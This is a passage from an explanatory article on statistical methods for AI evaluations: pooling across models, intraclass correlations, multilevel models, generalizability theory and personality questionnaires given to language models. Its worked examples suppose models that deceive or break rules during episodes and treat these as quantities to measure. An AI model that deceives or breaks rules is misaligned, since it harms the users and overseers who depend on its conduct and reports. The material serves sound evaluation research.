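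When several AI models each complete many episodes from one fixed prompt, stationarity holds almost by construction within each model, provided its weights, instructions and settings stay the same and nothing carries over between episodes. Each episode is then a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the model, unlike a person, is no more tired or practised in the 900th episode than in the first. Stationarity fails if the developer updates the model halfway through, if the model keeps notes between episodes, or if the task involves a live website that changes. A partial check is the autocorrelation, the correlation of a measure with its own earlier values, which should be close to zero for independent episodes from a fixed prompt. By contrast, Hamaker and Hoekstra give the example of a man whose anxiety on one day has a correlation of 0.36 with his anxiety on the day before. Homogeneity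 fails across models, because different models have different averages and may have different correlations too.

The reverse is true for steps within an episode. All episodes of one model from one prompt start with the same probabilities, so a single process generates them all, but the steps are not stationary. A model that is fixing a bug typically reads files first, then edits code and runs tests, and everything it has written becomes part of the input to its next step. If messages get longer and errors more frequent towards the end of an episode, length and error rate will be correlated across steps even if neither affects the other. An early wrong guess can also affect the whole rest of the episode, so one very long episode can't replace many separate ones.

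Comparing episodes at the same step removes the trend they share, but it creates a selection problem. For example, only episodes that last at least 50 steps can be compared at step 50, and many of those may be going badly.

### How the levels combine

*The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation* (Hamaker, 2024) examines how the correlation in a single cross-section depends on the correlations within and between persons. The formula for this relationship is the one that gave −0.45 for the nine invented episodes.

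Write $x_{ij}$ for the score of model $i$ in episode $j$, and split it into three parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu_x + b^x_i + w^x_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the overall average, $b^x_i$ is how far the model's own average lies from it, and $w^x_{ij}$ is how far the episode lies from the model's average. Split the other measure, $y$, in the same way. The covariance of $x$ and $y$ is the average product of their deviations from the overall averages, and multiplying out those deviations gives four terms. Two of them pair a $b$ with a $w$. They vanish, because $b$ is constant within a model while $w$ averages zero there. This leaves

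$$\text{Cov}(x,y) = \text{Cov}(b^x,b^y) + \text{Cov}(w^x,w^y).$$

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. By the definition of the intraclass correlation, the standard deviation of $b^x$ is $\sqrt{ICC_x}$ times that of $x$, and the standard deviation of $w^x$ is $\sqrt{1-ICC_x}$ times that of $x$. Substituting these, and doing the same for $y$, then dividing by the standard deviations of $x$ and $y$, gives

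$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{ICC_x\,ICC_y}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-ICC_x)(1-ICC_y)}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

Suppose that half the variance of each measure lies between models, so both weights are 0.5. If the correlation is +0.8 between models and −0.6 within them, the pooled correlation is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1. An analyst who saw only this figure would report that the measures are almost unrelated, although they are strongly related at both levels, in opposite directions. The analyst couldn't recover the two correlations from the pooled one, because −0.6 between models and +0.8 within them also gives +0.1, as does +0.1 at both levels.

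Now suppose that the intraclass correlations are 0.1 and 0.9, and that the correlation is 0.5 both between models and within them. Each weight is $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$, so the pooled correlation is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3, which is lower than the correlation at either level. Hamaker explains that this happens because the formula is a weighted sum, not a weighted average. The weights add up to 1 only when the two intraclass correlations are equal, and here they add up to 0.6. An evaluator could easily meet such a case, for example if the number of steps varies mostly from episode to episode while the habit of adding safety warnings varies mostly from model to model. Each measure would then vary mostly at the level where the other varies little.

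The formula can also be used to infer a relation that nobody has measured. In another of Hamaker and Hoekstra's examples, a survey finds no relation between coffee and nervousness, but diaries show that every participant is more nervous on days when they drink more coffee. If the survey and the diaries describe the same population, the between-person correlation must be negative, so people who habitually drink more coffee are calmer on average. The within-person and between-person correlations need not agree, and *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) also illustrates this with simulations.

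The within-person correlation $r_{\text{within}}$ can also differ from the average of the individual correlations. In supporting material for the paper, Hamaker imagines a population in which the covariance of two measures is 1 for everyone. Both measures have a variance of 1.25 in half of the people and 5 in the other half. The individual correlations are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, with an average of 0.5. But the formula divides the average covariance by the average variance, which gives 1/3.125 = 0.32, because people whose scores vary more count for more. If the intraclass correlations are again 0.1 and 0.9 and the between-person correlation is 0.5, the pooled value falls to 0.246. A single erratic AI model could dominate $r_{\text{within}}$ in the same way, so it helps to report each model's own correlation as well.

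All of this applies to true averages. When each model has only a few episodes, noise in its observed average distorts both the intraclass correlation and the correlation between models.

### A regression that separates the levels

A multilevel regression can estimate both relations at once. In its usual form it splits the predictor in the same way as the derivation above:

$$y_{ij} = a + \beta_W(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i) + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_i + u_i + v_i(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i) + e_{ij}.$$

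The term $x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i$ is the predictor centred on the model's own mean. It shows whether an episode was long or short for that model, and its coefficient $\beta_W$ is the within-model slope. The model's mean $\bar{x}_i$ is a separate predictor, and its coefficient $\beta_B$ is the across-model slope. The term $u_i$ lets models differ in their general level of $y$ for reasons unrelated to $x$, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual for each episode.

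For the nine invented episodes, $\beta_W$ is 0.1, or one more violation for every ten steps above the model's usual length. $\beta_B$ is −0.033, or one fewer violation for every 30 extra steps in a model's average length. A simple regression that ignores which model produced each episode gives a slope of −0.02. Unlike the pooled correlation, this pooled slope is a weighted average of $\beta_B$ and $\beta_W$, where the weight on $\beta_B$ is the predictor's intraclass correlation, 0.9: 0.9 × (−0.033) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.02.

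The remaining term, $v_i$, allows the within-model slope to vary between models. All three slopes are equal in the invented table, but the data of Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is unusual in people, and there is no reason to expect it of AI systems. If the slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 31% of models have a negative slope, meaning that their longer episodes go with fewer violations. A regression without $v_i$ would give only the average slope of 0.1, usually with too narrow a margin of error, which is another case of pseudoreplication.

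Some methods assume equal slopes. According to *Corrigendum: Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bland and Altman introduced one such method in 1995. It removes the differences between participants' averages and fits one common relation within participants. That relation is a reasonable summary when the individual slopes are similar, and a plot of each model's data will usually show whether they are.

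Fisher and colleagues have reservations even about varying slopes. They argue that a multilevel model describes each person as a deviation from the group's estimate and so does not capture true variation within the person. Such a model pulls individual slopes towards the average, most strongly for people with few observations. Fisher and colleagues had 130 observations per person, enough to analyse each person separately, as they did. If there are only ten episodes per AI model, separate slopes would be mostly noise, so some pull towards the average is probably an improvement.

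Researchers also centre data on group means when they study language models' internal representations. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the angles between a model's representations of concepts to try to predict which pairs it would fail to combine. Broad features such as the type of prompt dominated the angles between the raw representations, so the researchers subtracted the average representation of each cluster of similar prompts, and their predictions improved.

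### What a correlation within a unit can say about causes

It is tempting to treat the within-model slope as the effect of episode length. Julia Rohrer and Kou Murayama warn against this step for people in *These Are Not the Effects You Are Looking For* (2023). Within-person comparisons remove confounders that stay constant, they explain, but not those that change. The algebra shows why. Suppose that violations depend on length $x$, on a constant feature $c$ of the model, such as its developer's policy, and on something $t$ that changes between episodes, such as the difficulty of the task:

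$$y_{ij} = \beta x_{ij} + \gamma c_i + \delta t_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Subtracting each model's averages gives

$$y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i = \beta(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i) + \delta(t_{ij}-\bar{t}_i) + (e_{ij}-\bar{e}_i).$$

The developer's policy has dropped out of the equation, whether or not anybody measured it. Task difficulty remains, and if hard tasks also take longer, the estimate of $\beta$ includes the effect of difficulty.

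In a made-up example, one model completes 200 episodes of an easy task and 200 of a hard one. It breaks a rule in 5% of the easy episodes and 30% of the hard ones, regardless of length. The long episodes include 40 easy ones and 160 hard ones. Over all 400 episodes, the model breaks a rule in 25% of the long ones (50 of 200) and 10% of the short ones (20 of 200). The within-model correlation between length and rule-breaking is therefore positive, even though length has no effect.

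Evaluators, unlike psychologists, can repeat exactly the same task. Centring on the average for each combination of model and prompt then removes task difficulty as well, since it is constant within the combination. Events within an episode can still affect the correlation. A tool may fail by chance, which makes the episode longer and also gives the model a reason to go around a restriction. Causation may also run the other way, if a model that attempts something forbidden is blocked and has to start again. Only an intervention, such as the randomly assigned step limits mentioned earlier, can address these problems.

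The subtraction removes $c_i$ only if its influence is constant across episodes. If a developer's safety training matters mainly in long episodes, it changes the slope itself, and centring does not remove that change.

Sometimes a researcher wants to study a feature that stays constant within a person. Rudnev's *In defense of cross-sectional studies* gives the example of a woman who has been religious all her life and opposes abortion. A study that followed her for five years would find no relation between her religiosity and her views, because her religiosity never changes. It would be absurd to conclude that religion has no influence on her views. Only a comparison with other people can suggest what she would think if she were less religious. Rudnev suspects that such stable characteristics are often the most important.

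Rudnev's argument applies fully to AI models, because their training ends before an evaluation begins. But comparing models brings back all the confounders that centring removed, and he accepts that the inference needs serious assumptions, mainly that different individuals can represent different states of a single individual. Researchers studying people often have no better option, but AI developers can compare training runs with and without the feature of interest.

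### Pooling fifteen languages

A study of African languages shows how large the error from pooling can be in real language-model data. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) studied when a small model should pass a question to a bigger one. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 9,000 test examples, 600 in each of 15 languages. For each example, Ogunade measured how much more probability the bigger model gave to the correct answer than the small one did, and correlated this gain with statistics of a model's internal representations, adjusting for the small model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the tokenizer had split its words.

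The statistical problem is the same here, although the groups are languages and the study concerns internal statistics rather than conduct. One statistic, angular dispersion, measures how much the internal vectors for the parts of a text differ in direction. Another, effective rank, measures how many dimensions those vectors actually use.

| Statistic | Share of variance between languages | Pooled correlation with the gain | Within-language correlation |
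|---|---|---|---|
| Angular dispersion (layer 8) | 76% | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank (layer 12) | 4% | −0.009 | −0.127 |

Pooling makes the relation for angular dispersion look almost five times as strong as it is within a language, and almost completely hides the relation for effective rank. Someone who chose between the two by their pooled correlations would choose the wrong one. Ogunade also replaced the gain in probability with a measure of whether the bigger model's answer went from wrong to right or the reverse. With that measure, the correlation for effective rank changed sign, from +0.050 pooled to −0.027 within languages, though the within-language value can't be distinguished from zero after correcting for the number of statistics tested.

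The variance share alone does not reliably show how misleading a pooled correlation is. Ogunade tested this on 27 combinations of model, layer and statistic, found a strong relation for one model (0.92) but weak ones for the other two (0.13 each), and dropped the idea. This is unsurprising given Hamaker's formula, in which the pooled correlation also depends on the variance share of the other measure and on the correlation between the language averages. However, the formula can't be used to work out that between-language correlation from the published figures. Doing so gives about 0.87 for angular dispersion but about 1.5 for effective rank, and a correlation can't exceed 1. This is probably because Ogunade's correlations use ranks and adjust for other variables, while his variance shares do neither. Anyone who wants the between-language correlation has to calculate it directly from the data.

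Even the within-language correlation of −0.127 was of little practical use. None of the signals Ogunade tried, alone or combined, did better than sending every question to the bigger model.

In the same data, the choice of unit affects whether one model appears better than another. Of two larger models in the study, one was right on 54.5% of the examples and the other on 52.3%. If the 9,000 examples are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points, and the first model appears better. But it was 22 points ahead in Igbo and 14.5 points behind in Amharic, and it led in seven languages and trailed in eight. When Ogunade resampled whole languages first and then examples within them, the interval ran from −3.5 to 8.3 points, which includes zero.

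## Repeated runs of language models: how much of a score belongs to the model

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and its answers may change again when someone rewords the prompt, so any score reflects the model, the wording and chance. Researchers can estimate how much each contributes by repeating the measurement many times. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard test of creativity. They wrote ten versions of the request and collected 100 answers from each model to each version, 12,000 in all. Software scored the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency.

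| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

A score depends on the combination of model and prompt when a model responds unusually to particular wordings. Grok 4.1 was the most original of the 12 models when the prompt called it the most creative person on the planet, but it ranked as low as 11th on other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on all ten prompts.

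These shares depend on both the prompts chosen and the models. None of the prompts asked for a particular number of ideas, which is likely why they explain so little of the variation in fluency. A request for exactly 20 ideas would probably have had a large effect. Four of the ten versions changed only the phrasing, format, order or spelling, and they scored about the same as the plain request. Most of the 36% for originality must therefore come from the versions that changed more, and a study that used only paraphrases would have found a much smaller share.

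A behaviour can have a lot to do with the model even when the model share is small. If all 12 models had refused to help with a crime, the model share of refusals would have been zero, even if every refusal came from the models' training.

The published margins of error are too narrow for most purposes. Haase and colleagues estimate that prompts account for between 35.8% and 37.1% of the variation in originality, but they calculated this range by resampling answers from the same models and prompts. They used only ten prompts, and a different set could easily move the share by ten percentage points.

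### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, uses variance shares to plan better measurements. It treats an observed score as one draw from all the scores that other, equally acceptable prompts, judges or occasions would have produced. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from prompts, from judges and from occasions. A decision study then uses these estimates to calculate how precise an average score would be under any proposed design, such as five prompts and two judges.

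The calculation depends on what the evaluator wants to decide. If the aim is to rank models that all answer the same prompts, it doesn't matter that some prompts draw more originality from everyone. With $P$ prompts and $R$ answers to each, the reliability of the models' averages is

$$\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{model}\times\text{prompt}}/P + V_{\text{repeat}}/(PR)},$$

where each $V$ is a variance share from the table. For originality, one answer to one prompt gives a reliability of 0.64, and 100 answers to that prompt raise it only to 0.77. One answer to each of ten prompts gives 0.95 at a tenth of the cost. If the evaluator wants to know whether a model's originality exceeds a fixed threshold, the general effect of the prompts matters too, and $V_{\text{prompt}}/P$ joins the denominator. The three values then fall to 0.41, 0.46 and 0.87.

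*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends this analysis to the scoring. Many evaluations use a language model to judge other models' answers. Messing took 141 answers by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three judges rate them repeatedly under several wordings of the instructions. Differences in how strict the judges were overall accounted for 44% of the variance of the average rating. The judges' disagreements over particular answers and their different reactions to the wording brought the total to 73%. Chance differences between repeated ratings accounted for less than 0.5%, because averaging over so many ratings had almost removed them.

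These are shares of the variance of a final average, so they can't be compared directly with the shares for single answers in the creativity study. Messing also treated each pairing of a prompt with an answering model as one item, so the analysis does not show how much the four models differed in safety.

An evaluator who uses one judge and one wording can't detect this error, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it. Messing simulated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on a single judge and wording performed reasonably well. With 2,000 comparisons, the extra data narrowed the intervals around one judge's results, and they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

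Researchers still have to decide which variations to include. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, four wordings of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Excluding it was sound because it no longer tested the same thing, but the decision is often harder for traits. A prompt that adds time pressure might unfairly distort a test of honesty, or it might create exactly the situation in which honesty matters.

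### Intraclass correlations with different groups

Two studies of agents report intraclass correlations (ICCs) of similar size that measure different things. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied each agent separately and grouped its attempts by question. In most experiments, the agent attempted every question 64 times. A high ICC means the agent reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where agents must find and combine facts from several documents.

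Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This rule can lead to rejecting a much better agent. For example, an agent that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50% and an ICC of 1. A new agent that solves every question 90% of the time has an ICC of 0, because all questions are equally hard for it. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean that the questions vary too little in difficulty.

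Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, treated each configuration of an agent as a group. Their agents had to complete four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' distances from images, using specialist models that other scientists had published. The researchers varied how much information the agent received about the specialist model, whether it wrote out its reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, the time limit, and which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it used. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each task.

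Repeated runs of the same configuration often gave different results. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished within the time limit in some runs but not in others. On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained 39% of the variance in the scores of completed runs, or 46% after the researchers removed runs that finished without a genuine attempt. They report both figures because selecting runs by outcome can bias the estimate.

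*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same questions with typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes that left the correct answer the same. Up to half of the variance in whether a model was right was between versions of the same question. The researchers ran each version only once, so this figure also includes chance variation, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

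| Study | Groups | What varies within a group | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | 12 models | prompts and repeated answers | 0.41 (originality), 0.51 (fluency) |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | questions, for one agent | repeated attempts | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | configurations, for one task | repeated runs | 0.39 (completed), 0.46 (genuine attempts) |
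| Romanou and colleagues | questions, for one model | wordings | about half or more |

To claim that some models are more honest than others, an evaluator needs an ICC for honesty with models as the groups. An ICC of 0.7 with questions as the groups could occur even if all the models were equally honest. Only the creativity study in this table uses models as the groups.

### How many runs are enough

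Suppose that models are the groups and that the ICC of some trait is 0.1, so a tenth of the variance between single episodes comes from differences between models. Averaging $n$ episodes per model leaves those differences intact and divides the remaining variance by $n$. The reliability of the averages is therefore

$$\rho_n = \frac{ICC}{ICC + (1-ICC)/n} = \frac{n\cdot ICC}{1+(n-1)\,ICC}.$$

With ten episodes per model, this is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so nearly half of the variance between models' average scores would be noise. To reach 0.8, a common threshold, evaluators would need 36 episodes per model.

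With the ICC of 0.46 for genuine attempts, five runs per configuration are enough, and Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about that number. But the number needed varies widely by task. The galaxy task needed about seven runs, and a quiz about astronomy needed 54. Nearly all agents in the quiz relied on the same specialist model, so their scores barely differed between configurations. Low reliability can therefore mean that the systems being compared hardly differ, even when each score is fairly precise. If every model on the market obeyed a rule in 99% of episodes, an evaluator could measure that rate very accurately and still be unable to rank the models.

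Individual averages can be imprecise even when reliability is acceptable. Over all completed runs of the galaxy task, five runs gave a reliability of 0.71, but the 95% interval around a typical configuration's average was plus or minus 92% of the distance between a trivial answer's score and the specialist's.

The same arithmetic shows how much information correlated observations contain. If any two of $n$ observations in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average, is

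$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

An episode of 200 steps with a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ between steps counts as 200/40.8, or about five, independent observations. Making the episode longer hardly helps, because the effective number of observations cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or five. Twenty such episodes would count as about 98.

In the GAIA data, GPT-5 with web search attempted 53 of the easier questions 64 times each, with an ICC of 0.77 over questions. For estimating its accuracy on new questions of the same kind, those 3,392 attempts are about as informative as 68 independent ones. One of the formulas in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper divides by the full number of attempts, which would make the standard error about seven times too small for that purpose. The paper gives better advice on dividing a fixed number of attempts between questions and repeats. In its example, where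 the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 attempts each.

A high ICC over models makes it easier to rank the models in the study, because each episode gives more information about its model, but it also makes pseudoreplication worse. With an ICC of 0.5, 100 episodes of one model are about as useful for estimating the average over all models as one episode from each of two models.

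### The model or the whole system

Most evaluations attach the score to the name of a model, although they test a larger system. Wiedmann and colleagues define the model as the language model itself, which has no memory between calls and can't act on its own. The harness is the software around it, which runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and manages its input at each step. Together they form an agent. Haase and colleagues point out that even the "model" in the creativity study included each provider's default settings and servers.

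In the scientific tasks, what the agent was told mattered more than which model it used. Wiedmann and colleagues measured the effect of each factor as the range of average scores across its settings, divided by the standard deviation between repeated runs. For the three tasks with useful specialists, the effect of information was 1.9, 1.5 and 1.5, compared with 0.7, 0.2 and 1.3 for model size. This comparison depends on the settings tested, since the information ranged from nothing to a complete recipe, while the models were three sizes from one family. A more varied set of models might have produced a larger effect. In a repeat of the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect.

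An evaluator might regard how diligently a model checks its work as part of its character. In about three quarters of the runs in these experiments, the model checked only the format of its answer. With stronger instructions to check, the share of runs in which the model compared its results with a reference rose from 19% to 22%. Adding a tool that scored an answer on request roughly tripled that share, whatever the instructions. Some of the increase consists of calls to the tool itself, but the same models would have looked careless in an evaluation without it.

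The astronomy quiz shows that adding a tool can also make performance worse. The backbone model got 97% of the questions right on its own. When the systems ran as agents with access to a weaker specialist model, they used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. "Knows astronomy" fairly describes the model, but it would be a poor guide to the answers the agent gives users.

Messing found a similar problem on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and for variation between six harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The effect of a particular combination of model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.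 When two models are compared under one harness, the effect on the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), so a lead of 3 points could easily reverse under another harness.

It is usually safer to attribute a trait to the whole system, meaning the model with its harness and instructions, and a company needs to know about the system's traits before it deploys an agent. To attribute a trait to the model alone, the evaluator has to test each of several models with each of several harnesses and sets of instructions, and check that the differences between models persist. If they do, the evaluator can attribute the trait to the model over the range of systems tested. Without such a design, the evaluator can't tell whether the model tends to break rules or the harness makes the rules easy to miss.

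### Noise that two averages share

Ordinary noise in averages weakens the correlations between them. Two averages taken from the same episodes can also share noise, which makes them correlate even when the true averages don't. *Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (Haslbeck and Epskamp, 2024) uses simulations and a derivation to show this for people.

Suppose an evaluator scores ten episodes of each model, rating every episode for both deception and rule-breaking. Models that deceive more in the long run do not break more rules, but within each model, episodes with more deception also tend to have more rule-breaking, with a correlation of 0.6. The number of bad episodes among a model's ten varies by chance, which raises or lowers both of its averages together. The ten-episode averages are therefore correlated across models.

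The size of the effect follows from the same split of each score into the model's true average and the deviation of the episode. Averaging $n$ episodes divides both the variance and the covariance of the deviations by $n$. If the two measures have the same ICC, and therefore the same reliability $\rho_n$, the expected correlation between the observed averages is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_n\,r_{\text{between}} + (1-\rho_n)\,r_{\text{within}}.$$

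With an ICC of 0.1 and ten episodes per model, $\rho_n$ is 0.53, so a true across-model correlation of zero appears as 0.47 × 0.6, or about 0.28. With 50 models, the usual significance test would give a false positive about half the time, instead of one time in twenty. The false correlation shrinks to 0.12 with 36 episodes per model and to 0.05 with 100. With one episode, it would be 0.54, the pooled correlation from Hamaker's formula.

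Shared noise can also hide a real correlation. If the true across-model correlation were 0.5 and the within-model correlation −0.6, the observed correlation would be about −0.02.

The calculation assumes that the deviations are independent between models, which is true when each model gets its own random selection of tasks or repeats a single prompt. If all models get the same tasks, shared difficulty can't create a correlation across models, but chance variation and differences in how each model responds to particular tasks still can.

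The simplest remedy is to score the two traits on separate episodes, for example deception on one set of ten and rule-breaking on another. Chance variation in one set is then unrelated to chance variation in the other, so if the true correlation is zero, the measured correlation will be zero on average. The two sets should also use different prompts, in case a model reacts unusually to one of them, and preferably different judges, in case one judge is biased against a particular model. Noise will still weaken the measured correlation, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.26. Dividing by the reliability corrects this on average but magnifies the remaining error, so it works poorly with few models.

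Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the shared episodes and fit a multilevel model to both traits at once, which estimates the correlation between true averages separately from the correlation within language models. Haslbeck and Epskamp warn that fitting the multilevel model in steps can bring the problem back, and they name mlVAR, a popular package for analysing repeated measurements of people. A regression that uses each language model's observed average as a predictor can do the same. *Latent mean centering with brms* demonstrates a better method, using a general statistics package and data on people's urge to smoke. The method estimates the true averages together with everything else in the multilevel model, so the results reflect the uncertainty about those averages.

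### Software for evaluators

Evaluators no longer have to build such models from scratch, because the UK AI Security Institute has released software for them, HiBayES. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (*HiBayES*, 2025) advise against the common practice of averaging repeated answers before the analysis, because this discards information about how much the answers vary. The software uses the individual scores and pulls estimates for groups with few observations towards the average (partial pooling). It gives each estimate as a range of plausible values. If a safety policy sets a limit of 25% on some test, the user can see the probability that the true rate exceeds it, rather than treating 24.9% as safe and 25.1% as dangerous.

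The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement describes a trial on GAIA with four models at different levels of reasoning effort. The models always solved some tasks and never solved others. A statistical model that allowed the success rate to vary more widely fitted these results better than a simple coin-tossing model did, and it showed that more reasoning effort improved some models' performance. The *HiBayES* software reads logs from Inspect, the institute's program for running evaluations, and lets users repeat the same analysis on new logs. It is meant for people who have already explored their data and chosen candidate statistical models.

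At its release, HiBayES didn't model correlations across related tasks and domains, which the AI Security Institute listed as a possible future extension. An evaluator who wanted the across-model correlation of deception and rule-breaking therefore needed a more general package. Partial pooling also doesn't make up for a shortage of models. With four or five models, the estimated spread between them can depend heavily on the prior, as Wakefield found for election precincts. For the error that judges introduce, the institute's companion framework, *LLM judges on trial*, assesses the reliability of automated judges in the same analysis that answers the evaluator's main question.

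The analyst has to choose which levels to include in a multilevel model, because software can't reliably make the right choice. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. Its first multilevel model included the subjects but not the individual questions. Adding the questions reduced the standard error of a difference between two language models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points, because all six had answered the same questions. Five of the 15 pairs of language models differed significantly when each pair was tested on its own, but only three did after a correction for making 15 tests.

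## Personality questionnaires given to language models

Psychologists measure personality mostly by asking people to rate statements about themselves, such as "I am the life of the party". The best-known questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Giving these questionnaires to a language model costs very little, so if its answers predicted its behaviour, evaluators could skip much expensive testing.

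To check that a questionnaire works, psychologists give it to many people and calculate correlations across them. People who score as extraverts on one test should do so on another, and should also report more cheerful moods. With a language model, it isn't obvious what should replace the many people. Some researchers have used many prompts to one model and others have used many models, and the two choices have led to opposite conclusions about whether the same questionnaire works.

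### Fifty biographies in place of people

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) treated variations of a prompt as respondents. They tested 18 models, including Google's Flan-PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each variation told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies, with details such as a job in an animal shelter or a love of mushroom ravioli. Combining the biographies with five introductions to the statements and five versions of the rating scale gave 1,250 respondents. Each respondent rated 419 statements, with a fresh prompt for each statement. The statements came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire (the IPIP-NEO), a 44-item one (the BFI), and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. These figures are from the preprint, which the researchers later revised, and *Nature Machine Intelligence*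 published a version in 2025.

Across respondents, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 for the largest Flan-PaLM and for GPT-4o, and about zero for base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. In the larger instruction-tuned models, respondents with higher agreeableness also reported less aggression, as more agreeable people do. But the traits were less distinct than in people. Sühr, Samadi and Dorner (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that answers under different persona prompts did not separate into five independent factors.

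In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues told models which trait to express and at which of nine levels, using 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent", with qualifiers such as "extremely". Four models also wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts, and separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores and post ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

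These results support the claim that when a capable model plays a persona, the questionnaire detects which one, and the persona also shows in the model's writing. They don't support the claim that the model has the persona's traits when nobody requests them. Each correlation is calculated across prompts within a single model, so it doesn't depend on the model's average score. If GPT-4o had scored one point higher on extraversion under every prompt, the correlation would still have been 0.90.

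In the experiment with posts, the request is also a common cause of the questionnaire scores and the posts. The requested level had an average correlation of about 0.77 with the level expressed in the posts and, for 11 of 12 models, at least 0.80 with the questionnaire score. If the request were the only link between the scores and the posts, their correlation would be roughly the product of these figures, or at least 0.62. The observed correlation was 0.67, which leaves little for an underlying trait to explain, though the comparison is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of prompts.

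Each biography appears in 25 of the 1,250 respondents, so the respondents are not independent. For conclusions about new personas, the effective sample size is closer to 50.

### The same questionnaire across 56 models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the 300-item questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models without any persona and treated each model as one respondent. They wanted to separate traits from response bias, a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the statement.

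Psychologists guard against this habit with reverse-keyed statements. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both looks neurotic on the first statement and calm on the second. If $\theta_i$ is the trait of respondent $i$, $b_i$ the bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, the expected average answers to the two kinds of statement are

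$$F_i = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad R_i = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

The trait moves the averages $F$ and $R$ in opposite directions and the bias moves them in the same direction, so their covariance over respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If there are enough statements to make noise negligible and the correlation between $F$ and $R$ is $\rho$, then bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents.

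In a sample of 20,993 people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, which puts the share of bias at 9 to 16%. Across the 56 models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, which puts the share at 81 to 90%. Five models each gave the same number for every statement. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

A consistent bias also makes a bad questionnaire look reliable. Psychologists often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, meaning how strongly the answers to its items correlate with one another. Meyer and colleagues calculated this consistency across models for 29 instruments, some of them behavioural tasks, and found that it depended almost entirely on the proportion of reverse-keyed items (a correlation of −0.95). Instruments with few or no reversed items easily met the usual standard,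 but consistency fell to about zero on fully balanced instruments, where half the items are reversed.

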